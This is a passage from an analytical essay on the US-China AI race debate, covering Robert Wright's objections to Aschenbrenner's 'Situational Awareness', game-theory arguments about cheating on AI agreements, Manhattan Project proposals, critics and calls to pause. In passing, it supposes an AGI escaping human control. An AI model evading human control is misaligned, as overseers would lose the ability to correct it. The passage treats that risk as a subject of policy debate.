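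In intermediate cases, cheating has some chance of winning the game permanently, which gives the cheater 4 a round from then on. Otherwise both sides race and get 1. A patient government does better by showing restraint as long as the chance of a permanent win is below two thirds. This favours an early agreement over a late one, because a breakout is less likely to be decisive while superintelligence is still some way off. Aschenbrenner wants to offer the deal when superintelligence is closest, so he needs the American lead to offset the greater temptation to cheat.

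### Objections put to Wright

Rozenshtein raised the game-theory problem with Wright. He said that even the most extreme China hawks would agree that cooperation would be wonderful, just as the early nuclear strategists would have been happy for the superpowers to throw their bombs away but doubted that any institution could make it safe. Wright replied that he preferred decentralised governance. When Rozenshtein asked how the world would get there, Wright appealed for people to see past their tribal biases. He agreed that this would take something like a complete reversal of opinion in Washington.

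That reply only partly answers the objection. Biases can make a rival look more dangerous than it is, and correcting them would raise each side's estimate of *p*. But in a prisoner's dilemma, two governments that understand each other perfectly will still race. Wright would need to show that the United States and China are playing the other game, or that inspection could change the game they are in.

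Labenz described the case for racing as he thinks people at Anthropic see it. On this view, controlling AI smarter than humans may require help from very capable AI, so a lab should get as far ahead as it can and then use up its lead during the critical period. He thought they expected a lead of perhaps three to six months, in 2028 or 2029, and said he did not like those odds. That is much closer to the two months Aschenbrenner feared than to the two years he wanted.

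Wright answered that such a race would invite a Chinese attack and relied on too many assumptions. He also admitted that his opponents had "a good comeback", which is that reconciliation with China would also be hard to achieve. He thought the difficulty of both plans was a reason to slow down and allow more time to make either one work. This is persuasive if the slowdown is mutual, but he and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether it can be.

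Wright has also debated the subject with two specialists in technology and national security. In *The US-China AI Race* (2026), recorded on 8 June, he and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute discussed whether a global pause is possible and the case against global governance. On 5 November Wright released to the public his previously subscriber-only debate about AI and China with Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI.

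Harris explained his position at length in The Trajectory's *Jeremie and Edouard Harris*, where he and his brother said that trusting China on AGI is dangerous and pointed to its continuing espionage. Espionage matters more for an AI agreement than for most treaties, because if the leading country pauses and its rival can steal its best models, the rival can catch up without visibly breaking any rule. But spying can also support an agreement. During the Cold War, the superpowers used satellites to count each other's missiles. The strict secrecy Aschenbrenner wants for American labs would protect their models from theft during a pause, but it would also make it harder for China to confirm that they had paused.

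### Pausing without a treaty

On 20 November 2026 Wright published "It's Time to Start Governing AI", arguing that a national AI pause is needed and that the arguments against it "don't hold water". A national pause does not require an agreement with China. In the example above, though, the United States would restrain first and China would then choose. China would restrain if racing alone were worth 2 and race if it were worth 4.

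The example leaves out the United States' lead. A country that is six months ahead can stop for up to six months before its rival catches up, and use the time to find out whether the rival will stop too. Aschenbrenner would save any such pause for the middle of the intelligence explosion. Pausing earlier would leave less of the lead for that moment, but it would give diplomats time to negotiate before a breakout became so tempting.

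The United States and China showed some signs of diplomacy in the autumn of 2026. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged that the two countries were not ready to slow down but had plenty to discuss. Trump and Xi were due to talk about AI security at the White House on 24 September. The day before, in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagined Xi responding to a request for a slowdown by telling the Americans to deal with their own AI if it worried them. By early October the two countries had a new dialogue on AI, and the economist Martin Chorzempa discussed its prospects in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026).

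Chorzempa distinguished three races, one to build the most advanced models, one to spread AI through the domestic economy and one to spread it abroad. He also described how Beijing quietly supervises its AI labs, which suggests that it could enforce limits at home. If China cares mainly about spreading AI, limits on the most advanced models would set it back less than they would the United States, and it would be less tempted to break them. But it would also have less reason to open its data centres to foreign inspectors to address a danger it regarded as American.

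## How the debate spread and what became of the national project

*Situational Awareness* reached politicians and officials within months. Axios condensed it into ten takeaways on 23 June 2024, nineteen days after it came out, and called it a useful synthesis of conversations at the top of Silicon Valley (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). Goldman's *Fortune* profile of Aschenbrenner (2025) reports that policymakers and national security officials eagerly passed the essay series around. An AI governance specialist told Goldman that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading labs, and that Aschenbrenner's achievement was to package them for everyone else.

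Ivanka Trump shared the series on X on 25 September 2024, six weeks before her father won the presidential election. On The Cognitive Revolution, Wright mentioned her post as a sign that people were talking about the series. He added that Donald Trump already listened to several people in Silicon Valley because they had given him money. There is no public evidence that her post affected any of her father's decisions.

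### The Manhattan Project idea in Washington

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November 2024, recommended first that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They wanted the government to offer multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

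The recommendation resembles Aschenbrenner's Project, but there is little evidence that he inspired it. It does not mention him, and neither did Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, when he told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues himself. Kuiken had argued to them that the United States should always expect China to be further ahead than American intelligence suggests. He may well have read Aschenbrenner's series, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project predates it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

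The Commission's plan was also much less detailed than Aschenbrenner's. It offered money and priority but no secure site, chain of command or eventual bargain with China. Kuiken said the commissioners had left the details to the executive branch. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. That does not answer the question, because neither government would control an AGI that had escaped human control. The commissioners gave no evidence in nearly 800 pages that China was racing to AGI.

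*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the link to Aschenbrenner explicit. Jeremie Harris, whom Wright later debated, and his brother Edouard write that Silicon Valley had discussed a superintelligence project for years, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" when Aschenbrenner published. They also cite the Commission and link to Ivanka Trump's post. But they had been working on AI and national security since 2020 and had interviewed worried lab employees before the series existed, so Aschenbrenner probably did more to widen their audience than to shape their views.

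The brothers spent a year interviewing more than a hundred specialists, including special forces operators, lab researchers and people who build data centres. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. One researcher said colleagues joked that theirs was the leading Chinese AI lab. The national security professionals they interviewed saw a real possibility that China would watch an American lab come close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, quietly sabotage the lab and finish the work at home. If so, an American lead means little until the labs are secure, and going faster before then mainly helps China.

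Harris and Harris also want the American project to be part of an offensive effort to disrupt similar projects in rival countries from the beginning, which is close to what Wright fears. After several years of American sabotage, Beijing would find Aschenbrenner's eventual bargain even harder to believe.

The race with China predates *Situational Awareness*. Transformer traces American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Biden administration imposed its main chip controls in October 2022. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. Labenz had heard the same thing by 2024. Wright's explanation was partly commercial, because a company that frightens the government about China can ask for subsidies. This motive is a reason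 to check the companies' claims, which may still be true.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, called the series one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. But he told Goldman he worried that people in Washington who want to accelerate AI whatever the consequences would use it for their own purposes, regardless of what Aschenbrenner believed.

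### The other critics

Wright shares some of the other critics' objections, but not the most common early one, that AGI would not arrive by 2027. Kannegieter made this case in August 2024, pointing out that GPT-4 got at most 10 percent of sums right once the numbers reached five digits, and that the best model scored 43 percent on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84. Newer models have overcome nearly all the limits he cited. Wright never relied on such limits. In November 2024, when the press was widely reporting that AI progress had stalled, he told Labenz that he expected it to continue by other routes. He was less sure that AGI would lead to a sudden takeoff, and wanted to know how much of the hawks' case would hold without one.

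Kannegieter's political argument has held up better. He warned that leaders who think a contest is existential and nearly over can justify almost anything, and cited the domino theory, which helped take the United States into Vietnam. Wright uses Vietnam the same way and adds Iraq, describing both as wars against countries that did not threaten the United States.

The commentator Richard Hanania comes closer to Wright's main objection. He thinks *Situational Awareness* could itself cause China to race. Aschenbrenner had admitted to Dwarkesh Patel that this was a difficult tradeoff, and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him. Hanania replies that this misses the danger, because if enough Americans read the series, the US government will come to treat AI as a national security issue and China's will copy it.

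Hanania's evidence comes from biotechnology. Americans have long predicted that China would breed genetically enhanced children, but China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he produced the first gene-edited babies. Hanania argues that this happened because officials tend to do what seems normal for people in their position, and no other government was editing babies.

Wright also expects American policy to change Chinese policy, but he thinks China would be acting out of fear. If China is reacting to threats, public reassurance and talks should help, but if it is copying American priorities, a presidential summit on the dangers of superintelligence might alert Beijing to how important superintelligence is. Hanania therefore suggests tightening security at the labs quietly, although he is also more hopeful than most people that China would agree to slow down.

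After two years of American talk about a race, China has not yet launched the crash programme that Wright feared such talk would provoke, or the all-out AGI effort that Aschenbrenner told Americans to plan for. According to Transformer's 2026 article, China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI in its new five-year plan, and it has not gathered the country's computing power into one place. The race talk may have had a smaller effect, though. A Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that Washington's new AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

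Other critics doubt that anyone can win an AI race. *Panda vs. Eagle*, an essay from the week of Ivanka Trump's post, quotes Aschenbrenner's admission that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, and concludes that a race makes sense only if control is possible. The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the similar "entente" strategy of Amodei and the RAND Corporation as contrary to America's security interests. Wright takes the danger seriously, but his argument does not depend on it. He told Labenz that even if the most frightening scenarios are wrong, an arms race will speed up the economic and social disruption that AI is already causing. He added in passing that China has more interest in regulating AI because its government is authoritarian, and that it might come out ahead by remaining more stable.

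The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, grants that the United States would probably reach AGI first and asks what it would do next. During a year's lead it could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, sell China the technology, or enjoy rapid economic growth until China caught up. Gwern wants supporters of a race to choose one and explain why a real government would carry it out. Aschenbrenner, whom Gwern does not name, does propose a use for the lead, a bargain modelled on Atoms for Peace. It is harder for him to explain why a real government would follow through, and Wright also doubts that Washington could carry out the plan.

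### How far Wright's argument travelled

There is a record of Wright influencing one prominent podcaster, but none of him influencing policy. Bloggingheads.tv (2024) posted his conversation with Labenz on 27 November with a description that mentioned Amodei but not Aschenbrenner, so many listeners would not have known beforehand that the conversation dealt with Aschenbrenner's series.

In September 2026, nearly two years after his conversation with Wright, Labenz finished a three-part series on The Cognitive Revolution about a trip to China. The notes for the last episode credit that conversation for the idea of cognitive empathy. They also list *Situational Awareness* among the scenarios that "hyperstition" the race, meaning that they help to bring it about by making people believe in it. Labenz proposed trading American chips for Chinese expertise in solar power, batteries and robotics,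 so that the two economies would depend on each other again. He had doubts about China hawks similar to Wright's before they recorded the 2024 episode, and had already put them in writing, which is partly why Wright invited him.

Wright has tried to reach more people. He emailed his 2025 conversation with Dan Hendrycks to all his newsletter's readers because he thought it was particularly important, though he said he does not usually do this with podcasts. In 2026, *The God Test* led to interviews with Fortune, Lawfare and Sinica. No official is known to have adopted a policy because of any of this.

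Since 2023, Wright has urged the American and Chinese governments to talk about AI. They have done so, but that isn't evidence that he persuaded anyone. *Panda vs. Eagle* recounts that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open a channel on AI. A year later, they jointly declared that they would keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. In 2026 the two governments considered new official discussions, and Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was expected to lead the American side. Bessent had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard.

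### The Project so far

As of December 2026, there is no US government AGI project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted. The leading labs are still separate, competing companies, and Congress has not voted trillions of dollars to combine them. The project is unlikely to exist in secret, since a merger of several of the world's best-known companies would be difficult to hide. Aschenbrenner's prediction could still come true on schedule, because he expected the core researchers to move to a secure site sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

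The government program closest in name to Aschenbrenner's national project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The department is connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's large collections of scientific data, and researchers will use them to train models and run experiments in fields such as fusion and materials. AI companies are partners and keep their own models. The order does not call for building superintelligence or put the companies under military command.

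The government has done the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted on overseas computing clusters. He objected to plans for them, asking, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that in November 2025 the Trump administration approved the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. A data centre complex under construction in the Emirates should eventually draw five gigawatts.

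The administration approved these sales partly because several of its officials did not share Aschenbrenner's premise that AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, took winning the race to mean that the world would run on American technology, and selling chips abroad helps with that. These officials agreed with Aschenbrenner that the United States must beat China, but rejected his main reason.

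This makes Wright's fear of war less pressing. A country might start a war if it expects a rival to gain total dominance, but it has little reason to start one because it is losing customers. But officials who do not expect superintelligence also have little reason to negotiate limits on it.

Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, predicted something like this outcome a month after the series came out. He accepted that AGI was coming and that armies would need it, but denied that governments would therefore take it over. Armies also need electricity, steel and computers, and no government ran a Manhattan Project for those. A government can let private firms do most of the work in the open and keep only the last few steps secret, as it does with a stealth bomber. He thought nuclear weapons were the exception because the government had to control so much of the supply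 chain.

So far events have favoured Tabarrok, although the government has moved closer to the labs. The notes to Labenz's China series mention a June 2026 executive order on pre-release access to models, and a Pentagon threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. That law lets the government compel companies to put defence work first. Using it on an AI lab would be a step towards the kind of control Aschenbrenner described, but a government can give a supplier orders without taking charge of its research.

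### Calls to slow down

Aschenbrenner expected the labs to hurry until the government stepped in, but in July 2026 many of their employees asked the government to help them slow down. More than 1,100 people at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July that called on Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter did not ask anyone to stop, but such tools would be useful for any agreement of the kind Wright wants.

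Two days later Wright discussed the letter with Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US. According to the chapter headings of the episode, *The intensifying slow-AI-down vibe* (Wright, 2026), they considered whether the letter asked for too little, why so many people who worry about AI safety are also China hawks, and whether self-improving AI is the wrong place to draw a red line. The headings don't include Wright's answers, but that November he called for a national pause, which went well beyond the letter.

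Amodei set out a more detailed plan the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

His plan would give the government a veto over the most dangerous work without making it run the labs. Aschenbrenner had dismissed regulation as too slow for an intelligence explosion, and having evaluators already working inside a lab would partly answer that objection. The wait also resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of giving up part of a lead to work on safety, but it would happen at every large step rather than once in the middle of the explosion.

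If the United States leads China by the three to six months that Labenz mentioned, a 60-day wait would use up at least a third of that lead and a 90-day wait could use up all of it, unless China waited too. Anthropic has long supported denying China advanced chips to preserve the lead, and regular waits would strengthen its case for those controls. Wright thinks the controls help make China feel threatened, and therefore less likely to wait.
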